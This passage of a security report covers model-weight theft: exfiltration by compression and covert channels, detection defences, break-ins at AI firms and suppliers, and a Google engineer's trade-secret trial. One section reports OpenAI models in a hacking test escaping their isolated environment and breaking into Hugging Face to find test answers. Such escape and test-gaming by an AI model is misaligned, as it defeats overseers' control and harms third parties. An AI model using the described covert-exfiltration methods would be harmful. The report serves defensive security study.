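| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8 | 55.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14 | 54.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28 | 48.4 |
| Qwen2-7B | 16 (original) | 1 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5 | 65.5 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7 | 61.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.5 | 11 | 48.5 |

The team repaired the smaller model by training it on a billion tokens, about 0.01 percent of the text in its original training. A model with random weights scored 25.6 after the same training, so the repaired model's knowledge must have come from the compressed file.

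The paper's main claim is compression by a factor of 16 or more with little loss. The best support for it is the 1.15-bit version of the smaller model, but that version is only about 14 times smaller than the original. It lost only 1.6 points on the exam but became clearly worse at predicting ordinary web text. Its average log loss rose from 3.28 to 3.69, so it typically gave the correct next token about two-thirds of the probability that the original did. The larger model lost 22 points at a milder compression, though it had only 50 million tokens of repair training and might have recovered more with additional training.

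Compressed by a factor of 14, the trillion-weight model would take about 13 days to transfer at one megabit per second, or 19 minutes at one gigabit per second. The paper also suggests that Llama-3-70B might shrink by a factor of 160. The same compression would cut the trillion-weight model's transfer time at one megabit per second from 185 days to 28 hours. But the researchers only measured how close the compressed weights were to the originals, and did not fully test whether the model still worked. They saw signs that larger models are easier to compress, though nobody knows whether this holds for models with a trillion weights.

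Brown and colleagues also estimate how long a theft through fake accounts would take:

time in days = (model size × compression ratio) ÷ (data sent to each account per day × number of accounts × share of the data that can hide stolen bits)

Their example is a model like GPT-4 with 1.8 trillion weights, or 28.8 trillion bits. They assume the attacker has up to 200,000 fake accounts, each receiving ten pages of text per day (240,000 bits), and that at most a tenth of this text can carry stolen data. At the resulting maximum of 4.8 billion bits per day, stealing the uncompressed model would take 6,000 days, or more than 16 years. Compressing it by a factor of 32 would cut this to 188 days. If each account also received one image per day, the compressed model could be stolen in less than four days.

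These results depend on some generous assumptions. Compressing the weights by a factor of 32 leaves half a bit per weight, and the smaller Qwen2 model had already lost eight points at 0.58 bits. The team also assumes a 0.1 percent chance of detection each day, however much data the attacker sends. A theft lasting 188 days then has an 83 percent chance of escaping detection, but that falls to 15 percent if the daily chance of detection is 1 percent.

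The same paper tests three defences. In one, the researchers trained a model so that its weights would be harder to compress, but this raised the cost of compression by only 3 to 10 percent, which would hardly delay a thief. In another, they transformed the weights at regular intervals without changing the model's answers, so that pieces stolen at different times would not fit together. An attacker can largely undo this with standard mathematics. The researchers cheaply recovered a useful layer this way, though recovering the whole model at once was much harder.

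They had more success with a watermark, a hidden message in the weights that records when and where a copy was made. Adding it took a tenth of a second, and it survived brief further training, but the team did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. A watermark also does not prevent theft, and the developer can read it only after obtaining the stolen weights, so it would do little against an intelligence agency that kept its copy secret.

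### Limiting and checking what leaves the server

The limits on outgoing data that RAND recommends for SL4 apply however an intruder got in. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) points out that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than that over its network. Even a trillion-weight model compressed by a factor of 160 would take up 12.5 gigabytes. The paper adds that developers can also compress their models' answers. Normal text compresses more easily than weights do, so this lets a developer set a tighter limit without cutting off customers.

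Anthropic uses such limits as part of a set of protections called ASL-3. When it introduced them, it expected them to become strict enough over time to make it very difficult to get the weights out before anyone noticed. Anthropic lists them among its measures against non-state attackers, so it was not claiming that they would stop a government.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft that builds on RAND's highest security level, proposes a defense against state attacks: a physical limit on the connection out of the area that holds the weights. The limit should hold even if every other protection fails. Larger transfers would have to go on encrypted storage devices. The draft acknowledges that this may make it infeasible to train one model across several sites. It also calls for chips that keep the weights encrypted everywhere except inside the processor,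 which would deny an intruder the starting position that Brown and colleagues assume. Current commercial chips fall short of this, partly because their makers do not design them to withstand physical attacks. The experts whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked developing a tamper-resistant hardware module for weights eighth in importance.

Developers can also check a model's answers for hidden data. A language model chooses its tokens partly at random, so an intruder who controls the server can encode stolen data by picking among plausible tokens. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a check in which a trusted second server replays the same prompt with the same random seed, the number that determines the random choices. An uncompromised server should produce almost the same tokens. On a model with 30 billion weights,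 this check reduced the information that an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent. The paper estimates that, with a terabyte of traffic per day, stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one. If the thief could compress the weights by a factor of 14, however, 200 days would shrink to about two weeks.

An honest server's output sometimes differs from the replay too, because small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) turned the earlier method into a simple alarm that went off at the first token classed as dangerous. The alarm went off on nearly every honest series of responses, and never on attacks by an intruder who did not know the seed. The paper's own method gathers evidence across many responses and is designed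 to keep the chance of ever raising a false alarm at or below 1 percent. It caught every such intruder, typically within 6 to 14 responses.

An intruder who knew the seed could do better by changing tokens only where two were nearly tied. On one model, such an attacker leaked about 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection for all 250 responses in the test. At that rate, leaking a 256-bit encryption key would take about 8,400 tokens, well under the number in the test. Leaking a trillion-weight model, even one made 14 times smaller, would take about 38 trillion tokens. The check therefore protects weights much better than it protects passwords and keys.

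### A leak built into a wireless chip

*Stealing AI Model Weights Through Covert Communication Channels* (Barbaza, Díaz-Rizo and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates part of an attack in which a dishonest chip designer or manufacturer adds a hardware Trojan, a hidden malicious circuit. The target is a small device that runs an AI model and communicates over Wi-Fi. The circuit reads the model's weights from the chip's memory and hides one byte of them in the opening signal of each Wi-Fi transmission. An attacker within range, perhaps 30 to 50 metres indoors, records the signals and reconstructs the weights. The attacker must already know the model's structure.

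This leaked about 3,105 bytes per second. At that rate, the largest model tested, a 22-megabyte image classifier, took just under two hours. With a weaker signal, errors damaged the copy, but the researchers could correct them by receiving the weights nine times and taking a majority vote on each bit, which would take about 18 hours for the largest model.

The prototype's circuit board had no room for an AI chip, so the researchers supplied the weights from outside. They showed that the radio leak works, but not that a hidden circuit can read the weights from a working AI chip. They argue that reading the weights would be easy for whoever designs or makes the chip.

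A buyer would find the Trojan hard to detect. It barely enlarged the circuit and did not disturb normal Wi-Fi traffic. Someone with the design files could trace the suspicious connection between the weight memory and the radio, but the victim in this scenario does not have them. A neural network trained on recordings of known covert channels can recognise this channel, but might miss a new type.

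The experiment matters more for cameras, drones and other small devices than for data centres. At 3,105 bytes per second, a 2-terabyte model would take about 20 years to leak. Data centres also connect their AI servers by cable rather than Wi-Fi, and they spread a large model across many chips. A manufacturer could still hide a malicious circuit in a data-centre chip, but it would need another way to get the data out, which Barbaza and colleagues did not test.

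### From an experiment to a theft

These experiments leave out much of what a state's hackers would have to do. Brown and colleagues assume the intruder is already on the server, while Barbaza and colleagues built the infected device themselves.

Carlini and colleagues came closest to a real attack, because they used a public service and the only difference was that they didn't risk having their accounts closed. Another team found the same weakness at about the same time, so a government laboratory could have found it too. Providers could check their records of past queries for signs that one had used it, but even a suspicious pattern would point to customer accounts rather than to a government. Thefts hidden in normal answers would be even harder to rule out, because the attacker designs them to leave nothing unusual in the logs.

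## Break-ins at AI developers and their suppliers

Since 2023, hackers have repeatedly broken into AI developers and the companies that store data or run software for them. Most public information about these break-ins comes from the victims, the security firms they hired, or employees who talked to reporters. Several of the victims' first statements turned out to be incomplete.

### The theft from OpenAI's internal forum

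Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details about the design of its technology from a forum where employees discussed their latest work. Two people familiar with the incident described it anonymously to the *New York Times*, whose story The Star republished as *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024). The sources said the hacker never got into the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. The story does not explain how the hacker got into the messaging systems.

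The hacker therefore took algorithmic insights but no weights. The value of those insights depends on which discussions the hacker read, and OpenAI has not made that public.

OpenAI's executives told staff about the theft at a meeting in April 2023 but did not tell the public, the FBI or other law enforcement. According to the two sources, the executives kept it private because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also believed the hacker was a private individual with no known ties to a foreign government, so they saw no threat to national security. The public found out in July 2024.

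The executives may have been right that the hacker was a private individual, but OpenAI could not easily check this without the evidence that intelligence agencies hold. It decided not to tell the FBI because of this belief, and so gave up its best chance of testing it. Even a private individual could have sold the material to a government later.

Some employees worried that China could steal OpenAI's technology in the same way. After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who managed technical programmes there, sent the board a memo saying that OpenAI was not doing enough to stop the Chinese government and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. The memo is not evidence that a state had attacked the company. OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the dismissal was politically motivated and that the company used a leak of other information as a pretext. OpenAI said it did not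 fire him over his security concerns, and that it disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

### Phishing emails to AI specialists

In May 2024, the security company Proofpoint described a phishing campaign against American AI experts in business, universities and government. The sender used a free email account, claimed to have a technical problem with an AI tool, and attached a compressed folder. Opening a file in the folder installed SugarGh0st, a program that lets an attacker control a computer remotely. Proofpoint counted fewer than ten targets, all of whom seemed to be connected to one leading American AI organisation, which it did not name.

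Such a short list suggests that the attackers wanted something specific, probably non-public information about generative AI. Proofpoint did not say that they obtained any, and it did not attribute the campaign to a government with high confidence. Earlier research had linked SugarGh0st to Chinese-speaking operators, but the program is a variant of Gh0st RAT, whose code has been public for many years, so other groups could have built something similar.

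OpenAI published its own account in October 2024. A group that it calls SweetSpecter, and suspects is based in China, had emailed employees at their work and personal addresses, posing as a ChatGPT user who needed help with error messages. The attachment again carried SugarGh0st. OpenAI said its security systems stopped the messages before they reached any work inbox. Proofpoint had used almost the same name for the attackers it described, so the two companies may have been describing one campaign.

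SweetSpecter's attempt to break into OpenAI is the clearest public case of a suspected state-linked group targeting a leading AI developer. OpenAI says the attempt failed. The group is suspected of being based in China, but that would not by itself mean it works for the Chinese government.

### Microsoft's email and DeepSeek's servers

The break-in with the clearest attribution in this section was at Microsoft, which then supplied the data centres that ran OpenAI's models. In late November 2023, hackers tried common passwords on many Microsoft accounts and got into an old test account that required only a password. They used the account's permissions to enter the corporate email system and read the mail of some senior leaders and of security and legal staff. Microsoft detected the attack on 12 January 2024, about seven weeks after it began.

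Microsoft blamed Midnight Blizzard, which the American and British governments had already identified as part of the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft at first said it had no evidence that the hackers had reached customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems, but in March 2024 it reported that they had used secrets found in the emails to get into some of its source code and internal systems. It reported no access to AI systems. It also said that the hackers had begun by looking for what it knew about them, so they were probably not after AI. The case shows that a Russian intelligence service could spend weeks inside the systems of a company that hosted leading models.

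DeepSeek gave much less detail when it complained of large-scale malicious attacks in January 2025. It published no technical report and didn't say that anyone had taken data. A researcher at the Chinese security company QiAnXin told state media that the attacks came from American IP addresses, but this is weak evidence of who was responsible, since attackers often rent machines abroad. Around the same time, Wiz, an American cloud security company, found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password, so anyone who found it could read it without special skill. It contained more than a million log entries, including users' chats and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported it. Nobody has shown that an intelligence service found the database before Wiz did.

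### Fireworks AI and the companies connected to it

AI developers share data with many outside companies. In November 2025, an attacker broke into Mixpanel, which analysed how customers used OpenAI's developer website. ITPro's *OpenAI hailed for ‘swift move’ in terminating Mixpanel ties after data breach* lists names, email addresses and approximate locations among the stolen data. The attacker did not get passwords, API keys (the secret codes that let a customer's software use a model) or chats, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI suffers a data leak after third-party analytics vendor Mixpanel was compromised*. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel and warned customers that the attacker could use the details to write convincing phishing emails.

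In a more serious case, Fireworks AI discovered an intrusion on 6 October 2026. The company runs openly available models for more than 10,000 business customers. The intruder had used its internal credentials to open settings where customers stored passwords and keys. Fireworks first said it had found no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* reports that Fireworks later found the intruder had also affected "secrets, datasets, and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts.

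The second breach came through one of Fireworks' own suppliers. On 23 October, an attacker broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, and a day later used that access to run an unauthorised program on them. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports, citing Bloomberg, that tens of thousands of files were exposed.

Fireworks hired Unit 42, the investigations arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Greig (2026) reports in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* that the investigators blamed the first breach on a well-known criminal group that was after money. Fireworks has not published the group's name or the evidence. It is less clear who carried out the second breach. Greig describes the attackers as cybercriminals, but UNN says that investigators had not yet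 identified them.

The stolen credentials then led to other companies. One of them was Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool and belongs to SpaceX. Network Security Magazine's *Cursor Says Stolen Fireworks AI Key Led to Trojanized Claude Code Extension* sets out the chain of events:

1. Cursor had given Fireworks a key to a storage area that the two companies used to share data. The attacker obtained this key and copied records of users' coding sessions, most of them from 2025.
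2. Some of the records contained passwords and keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used them to get into online services that Cursor's staff relied on, and found further credentials there.
3. On 29 October, the attacker used one of these credentials to replace Claude Code, an Anthropic coding tool that Cursor offered in its marketplace, with a tampered copy.

The tampered copy of the Claude Code extension was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users received it. It tried to install a hidden way for the attacker to log in to their computers. According to CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension*, a key step would have failed on most machines because it required administrator rights. Cursor said the attacker had not reached its production systems or customers' code repositories. Rojas (2026), in *Cursor traces marketplace breach to stolen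 Fireworks AI credential*, quotes Cursor confirming that the stolen data led to the tampered copy.

Uber and the workplace software maker Notion also lost customer data through Fireworks. The Russian business magazine Инк reports that Uber was notifying nearly 150,000 drivers whose names, addresses or licence numbers the thieves had taken.

This break-in closely resembles RAND's example of the retailer robbed through its heating contractor, except that the intruder moved from theft to manipulation within weeks. That was possible because the same kind of credential that lets someone read a system can also let them change it. A state that wanted to plant harmful code on programmers' computers could follow the same steps.

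### The market for stolen model access

Fireworks was one of many victims that month. In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms* (2026), Wiz researchers Read and McCarthy counted nine AI development platforms that had disclosed incidents in October 2026. By early November the count had reached 14, according to Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026). One platform, Zeabur, announced that it would close because of its breach. Wiz found no vulnerability common to all the cases and had too little evidence to blame a single group.

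The intruders mostly searched for keys that give access to AI models. Using such keys at the victim's expense is known as LLMjacking. Wiz traced two stolen keys from theft to use. Within 30 minutes of the break-in, someone tested both with a single request. A small program then checked every day that they still worked. After four days, an attacker sent about 800,000 requests through the first key in 30 hours, and about 90 percent of them succeeded. A week after its theft, the second key turned up in what looked like a resale service, where one address made about 1.7 million requests in 13 hours. Wiz estimated the combined cost at more than $100,000 at list prices, according to Infobae.

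Criminals steal access to AI models to resell it. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, a service that offers unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month, while a comparable legitimate subscription costs $100 to $250. Google's threat intelligence researchers think Jet Night can make a profit only by using stolen keys. In another case, an attacker got in through a flaw in LiteLLM, software that companies use to pass requests to different models. Google attributes the thefts to several financially motivated groups in different regions.

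Even if the thieves had a criminal motive, someone else may end up using the access. Two of the October victims, OpenCode and CommandCode, said that the attackers wanted to distil models. American companies accuse Chinese developers of distillation, which Read and McCarthy think increases demand for stolen keys. If a developer buys requests from a reseller and trains on the answers, the model's provider sees only the robbed company's account. Neither victim has published evidence that a particular developer bought its keys.

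### An intrusion by OpenAI's own models

Hugging Face runs a website where developers publish and download AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reported that an intruder had reached some of the company's internal datasets and several credentials. The company said that an autonomous AI system had carried out the entire attack. Hugging Face had found no evidence that the intruder had tampered with its public models and datasets, and was still checking whether customers' data was affected.

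Five days later, OpenAI said the system was its own. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) explains that OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some of their usual safeguards removed. The models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment, but used a previously unknown software flaw to get onto the internet. They then looked for the answers to the test. In its statement, OpenAI says the models inferred that Hugging Face might have the answers and got in using stolen credentials and further unknown flaws.

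Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) reports that the models had used four accounts on four services. One was with Modal, a cloud provider, which said that the weakness was in a customer's code and that its own platform was never compromised.

A state was not behind this break-in, though an outside investigator who saw only the stolen credentials and the unknown flaws might reasonably have suspected one, since RAND's experts gave strong state operations the best chances with such flaws. The attribution is unusually firm because the organisation that ran the attacking system confirmed it. In most other cases in this record, the public has only the judgement of the victim or a security company.

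As AI systems become able to carry out such attacks, the skill an intrusion required will be weaker evidence of who was behind it. Hugging Face could not have known from the techniques alone whether the intrusion came from a foreign intelligence service, a criminal or a test that had gone wrong.

### Tampered software packages

Programmers build most software partly from free components that other people maintain. In one form of supply-chain compromise, an attacker takes over one of these components, and everyone who installs the next version may receive harmful code.

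One such attack hit axios, a JavaScript package for sending requests over the internet. CrowdStrike, an American security company, blames a North Korean group it calls STARDUST CHOLLIMA. Programmers and automated systems download axios about 100 million times a week, and CrowdStrike says the attack "likely" exposed millions of users. AI developers face this risk like other software developers, but CrowdStrike does not say that the group chose axios to reach them.

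Criminals use the same route, and some specifically target AI tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a group Google calls UNC6780, which has compromised software packages on several of the main sites where programmers find them. Its malware, Dustmaker, can hide files in the folders that AI coding assistants read. The group then steals credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

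Wiz has reported similar attempts by Storm-0940, a group it considers aligned with the Chinese state. *Agentic Attacks in the Wild* (McCarthy and Ramati, 2026) reports that the group used an AI-driven attack program called ARTEX to try to compromise software companies and reach other businesses through them. Calling the group "aligned" is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered the attacks.

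### CrowdStrike's 58 percent

Groups linked to China carried out more than 58 percent of the state-sponsored targeted intrusions that CrowdStrike (2026) observed against the technology sector between April 2025 and March 2026. This is the most widely quoted figure on state attacks on the industry. When CrowdStrike announced its annual report on technology companies in June, it said that China "steals" AI capabilities it cannot build.

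The figure covers far more than AI developers. TechInformed reports that CrowdStrike's technology sector consists of computer hardware, IT services and consulting, chips and software. A break-in at a company that manages email servers counts the same as one at an AI laboratory.

CrowdStrike also left out FAMOUS CHOLLIMA, the North Korean group behind many of the fraudulent IT workers, because its large number of operations would have dominated the results. The group accounted for 47 percent of all state-sponsored "interactive" intrusions in the sector, meaning those in which a person works inside the victim's network. If the remaining 53 percent divide up in the same way as CrowdStrike's targeted intrusions, including the group changes the picture considerably:

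| Attackers linked to | CrowdStrike's published share | Estimated share with FAMOUS CHOLLIMA included |
|---|---|---|
| China | 58.5% | 31% |
| North Korea | 22% | 59% |
| Iran | 14.6% | 8% |
| Russia | 4.9% | 3% |

The right-hand column is only a rough estimate, because "targeted" and "interactive" intrusions may not cover exactly the same incidents. CrowdStrike had a good reason to separate North Korea's fake employees, who mainly want salaries, from the Chinese groups, which mostly collect intelligence. The published column is better for studying espionage, but it does not show that China was behind most state activity of every kind. Criminals carried out 65 percent of all interactive operations against the sector.

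The published shares may rest on few cases. They fit 24, 9, 6 and 2 intrusions out of 41, or any multiple of these numbers. If the total was 41, five more North Korean cases would have reduced China's share to 52 percent. The count also leaves out any intrusion that CrowdStrike did not detect or could not link to a country.

CrowdStrike's blog post says that AI capabilities are "likely a high-value target" for China, given Beijing's aim of technological self-sufficiency. This is more cautious than what the company's announcement says about AI. Neither text names an AI developer that a Chinese group stole from. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, so it has a reason to prefer the stronger wording. According to TechInformed, the Chinese embassy in Washington told Reuters that China opposes hacking and that the accusations were smears.

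Google has more direct evidence of state interest in AI research. Infosecurity Magazine reported that in September 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described an espionage campaign by UNC6508, which it considers a Chinese state group. The hackers specifically sought unpublished AI research at academic, medical and military institutions in North America. The report does not mention a break-in at a company that develops leading models.

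### The record on stolen weights

The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio et al.) found no publicly confirmed theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier mentioned a leak of a leading model, but someone with a legitimate copy can leak a model without a break-in.

The finding is no longer literally true. Google's September report also covers extortion cases from the second quarter of 2026 in which attackers stole companies' AI models and threatened to publish them. ITmedia's Japanese article on the report, *サイバー攻撃者はAIを使うだけではない 企業のAI資産自体を狙い始めている*, gives the example of a healthcare organisation that had its own AI models and drug research stolen. The stolen models presumably included their weights.

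The Fireworks breaches may be another case. According to Инк, Fireworks said the intruders had compromised data that included model weights, whereas TechRadar quotes the company's phrase "incomplete models". Fireworks mainly runs open models, which anyone can download, so these were probably versions that customers were adapting for their own use.

None of these victims was a leading AI developer. No company or government confirmed that anyone stole the weights of a leading closed model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, in any of the incidents above. The finding still appears to hold for these models as of December 2026.

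One explanation is that nobody has managed to steal the weights. Weights are easier to guard than most of a developer's secrets, and developers have been adding defences. The distillation campaigns also suggest this. The September advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, quoted in CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, calls distillation the "critical core" of the accused companies' model development. A company that already had the weights of the best American models would have less reason to collect millions of their answers. However, an intelligence service that had stolen a model might keep it for its own use without telling any company.

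The behaviour of criminals offers some further support. Extortionists have to tell the victim about a theft to get paid, and they often threaten to publish what they took. A gang with the weights of a leading model could demand an enormous ransom, and outsiders would probably hear of it eventually. An intelligence service has reason to keep a theft secret, because the victim would improve its security if it found out.

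A developer may also have missed a theft or kept quiet about it. OpenAI did not disclose the forum theft, and the public learned of it more than a year later only because two people talked. Fireworks and Microsoft had to correct their first accounts of what the intruders had reached. Uber notified state authorities about its drivers' data, as American state laws require when thieves take details such as licence numbers. Those laws do not cover model weights, so they would not require a developer that lost only its weights to notify anyone.

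If the largest models compress as well as the small one that Brown and colleagues tested, a thief could smuggle one out in about two weeks, even over a slow connection. Some intrusions have lasted longer than that. The Russian hackers were in Microsoft's systems for about seven weeks before it noticed, and Read and McCarthy list an intrusion at Brev, an Nvidia service, that lasted from 4 to 20 October 2026. Neither group is known to have reached any weights, and the systems that hold them should be better guarded than corporate email, but a developer cannot assume that it would notice an intruder within two weeks.

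The lack of a confirmed case is fairly good evidence that no criminal gang has stolen a leading model, because a gang would struggle to profit from the theft in secret. It is much weaker evidence that no state has done so, because most well-resourced state attacks never become public, according to experts who spoke to RAND. Those experts may know of a theft or of several failed attempts, but outsiders cannot tell which.

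## The trial of a Google engineer who took AI trade secrets

The most detailed public record of the theft of AI secrets from a leading developer comes from the criminal trial of Linwei Ding, a Chinese citizen who worked as a software engineer at Google. Ding copied more than 14,000 pages of internal documents to a personal account while he looked for a job, and later for investors, in China. In January 2026, a jury in San Francisco convicted him of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. In August, the judge overturned the espionage convictions because prosecutors had not proved that Ding knew or intended that the theft would benefit the Chinese government.

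### What he took and how

Ding joined Google in 2019 and worked on the computers that train its AI models. A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers connect thousands of chips into a cluster and divide the work among them. Prosecutors said 105 of the documents Ding copied contained trade secrets about such clusters. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* lists the subjects: the design of Google's own AI chips (TPUs), its systems built from graphics chips, the software that lets the chips communicate and share work, and a custom network card. The list includes no model weights, and the documents are closer to algorithmic insights.

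The Wire China, a news magazine, reports that Ding copied text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the notes application on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files, and uploaded them to his personal Google account. He uploaded the first 129 files on 21 May 2022 and had uploaded nearly 600 documents by July. He continued until April 2023.

Google had software to detect employees taking confidential files. A member of its security team testified that copying the text into notes removed the authors' identifiers and folder names the software relied on. Google logged the uploads, but it logged about six million uploads and downloads from company devices every day.

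The two sides disagreed about how useful the documents were. According to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026), the prosecution's experts testified that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that Google had taken more than ten years to build. A defence expert found it very implausible that anyone could replicate even parts of the system from the 105 documents. Nobody tested either claim, since prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had sent the documents to anyone or opened them after uploading them.

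### Two start-ups and a talent plan

Ding spoke to Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology in May 2022, the month the uploads began. A recruiter had already introduced him to six other Chinese companies, with little success. Rongshu, a private start-up in which the payments company Ant Group had invested, offered him the post of chief technology officer in June. In August its chairman asked him to tell the company's engineers about Google's internal website. Ding suggested waiting until he was back in China. He said the documents were confidential, but what a person knew was no longer confidential once they had left the job.

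In early 2023, Ding and the chairman planned a supercomputer for training language models and tried to raise $5 million to $8 million. Three large investment firms turned them down, and Ding left Rongshu in late April. He then applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing programme that trains and funds start-ups. He listed a Google vice-president he had never met as a reference and gave an email address that prosecutors said he had set up himself. When MiraclePlus asked the supposed reference for a call, Ding downloaded voice-disguising software, though it is unclear whether the call took place.

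He began to seek out state bodies only after founding his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, in October 2023. In November he met with Lingang Group, a state-owned company in Shanghai, and wrote that it had offered to help invest 10 million yuan (about $1.4 million). He also visited a government-sponsored technology zone in Chongqing. At a MiraclePlus event in Beijing, he presented slides to investors in which he said Zhisuan would "replicate and upgrade" Google's platform, and listed a state-owned supercomputer maker and a ministry's research institute as possible customers.

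Around early December, Ding applied to a Shanghai district's talent plan, a government programme that recruits skilled people from abroad. In his application, he said he would help China build computing infrastructure on a par with the international level.

### How Google found out

Google came close to catching Ding in early December 2023, when its security team noticed he had uploaded 66 files, some with information about other employees. The team suspected he might be planning to leave and take colleagues with him. On a video call, Ding denied having or seeking another job. He signed a statement saying he had deleted any confidential documents, and the investigator closed the case.

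Ding took the call from China, where it was one in the morning. He had given his badge to an intern, who swiped it at the office so that Ding would appear to be there. His laptop's internet address showed that he was abroad, but Google did not compare it with the badge records.

He resigned on 26 December. Within days, someone outside the company told Google about his presentation in Beijing. About an hour later, Google suspended his access, then searched its logs and found the uploads. It informed the FBI on 5 January 2024, and agents searched his house the next morning, one day before his one-way flight to Beijing. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits Google with detecting the theft, but according to The Wire China, the company needed the tip to understand what he had done.

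An insider working for an intelligence service would have been harder to catch. Ding exposed himself by advertising Google's technology on stage, which an agent would have no reason to do. Without that presentation, he would probably have left the country with the documents before Google knew he had taken them.

### Two offences

American federal law distinguishes theft of trade secrets from economic espionage. For both, prosecutors must show that the information was a trade secret, meaning that its owner took reasonable measures to protect it and that it was valuable because it was secret. For theft of trade secrets, they must also show that the accused meant to benefit someone other than the owner, such as himself or a rival company. No foreign state need be involved. The maximum penalty for theft of trade secrets is ten years in prison for each count.

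Economic espionage carries up to 15 years in prison. Prosecutors must prove that the accused intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government or a body it controls or sponsors. A thief who cares only about money can commit economic espionage if he knows that a foreign government will benefit. Neither offence requires that the secrets reach anyone else, so a thief can be guilty even if he has only copied them to his own account.

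Prosecutors first charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of theft. In February 2025, they replaced these with seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of trade secret.

### The verdict

At the trial, Ding's lawyers argued that Google had not protected the documents well enough for them to be trade secrets. Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that they claimed more than 160,000 employees and contractors could open many of the documents. Some carried no confidentiality notice, and patents had already made part of the information public. The lawyers also said that Ding had never used, transferred or tried to sell the documents.

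Prosecutors replied that his copying matched his business plans and that he took more documents when investors asked for technical details. On 29 January 2026, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts after deliberating for less than three hours.

The jury evidently did not accept that wide access had removed the documents' legal protection. But letting 160,000 people open a document is very far from the compartmentalisation that RAND recommends for security.

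### Why the judge overturned the espionage convictions

Judge Vince Chhabria's doubts were mainly about timing. The law requires Ding to have had the Chinese government in mind when he committed the theft, but his contacts with state bodies came months after he had finished copying.

| Period | What Ding did with the documents | Whom he dealt with in China |
|---|---|---|
| May 2022 to April 2023 | Copied them to his personal account | Rongshu and private investors |
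| May to October 2023 | Nothing that prosecutors charged as theft | MiraclePlus |
| November 2023 | Nothing that prosecutors charged as theft | State-owned companies and local officials |
| December 2023 | Downloaded them to his own computer | A district government's talent plan |

Prosecutors tried to close the gap by treating the December download as a second theft. Chhabria rejected this argument at a hearing in May 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Former Google engineer convicted of stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese companies*. He said each upload could be a theft because Ding was taking new information each time, but in December Ding only moved files he had already stolen. Prosecutors also argued that a jury could infer Ding's plans in the spring from the November meetings. Chhabria called that "too great a leap".

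On 20 August the judge acquitted Ding of the seven espionage counts and upheld the convictions on the seven theft counts. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) reports that he saw no sign in the trial evidence that Ding's colleagues in China were affiliated with the government, or that Ding intended to give trade secrets to anyone in it. He said the evidence suggested only that between September and December 2023 Ding "developed an intent to make money off the Chinese government".

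A judge can overturn a guilty verdict in this way only if no rational jury could have reached it on the evidence, not merely because he would have voted differently. Chhabria found that prosecutors had failed to prove that Ding had the Chinese state in mind in 2022, but he did not find that Ding hadn't.

### The sentence and the appeals

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine, according to Miller's (2026) *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*.

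The sentence was far below the 70 months prosecutors had asked for, according to the Vietnamese news site Soha's *Ăn trộm 14.000 trang tài liệu mật AI mang về Trung Quốc*. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the sentence was above the standard range of zero to six months, which Chhabria said did not fully reflect how serious the theft was. Defence lawyers had asked for three months of home confinement and argued that Google had suffered no actual loss. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes Chhabria telling the court that Ding had made a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property".

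By October the Justice Department was appealing the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding was appealing his conviction. If the department wins, the appeals court can restore the jury's verdict on those counts without a new trial, and Ding could receive a longer sentence.

### Sanctions after the acquittal

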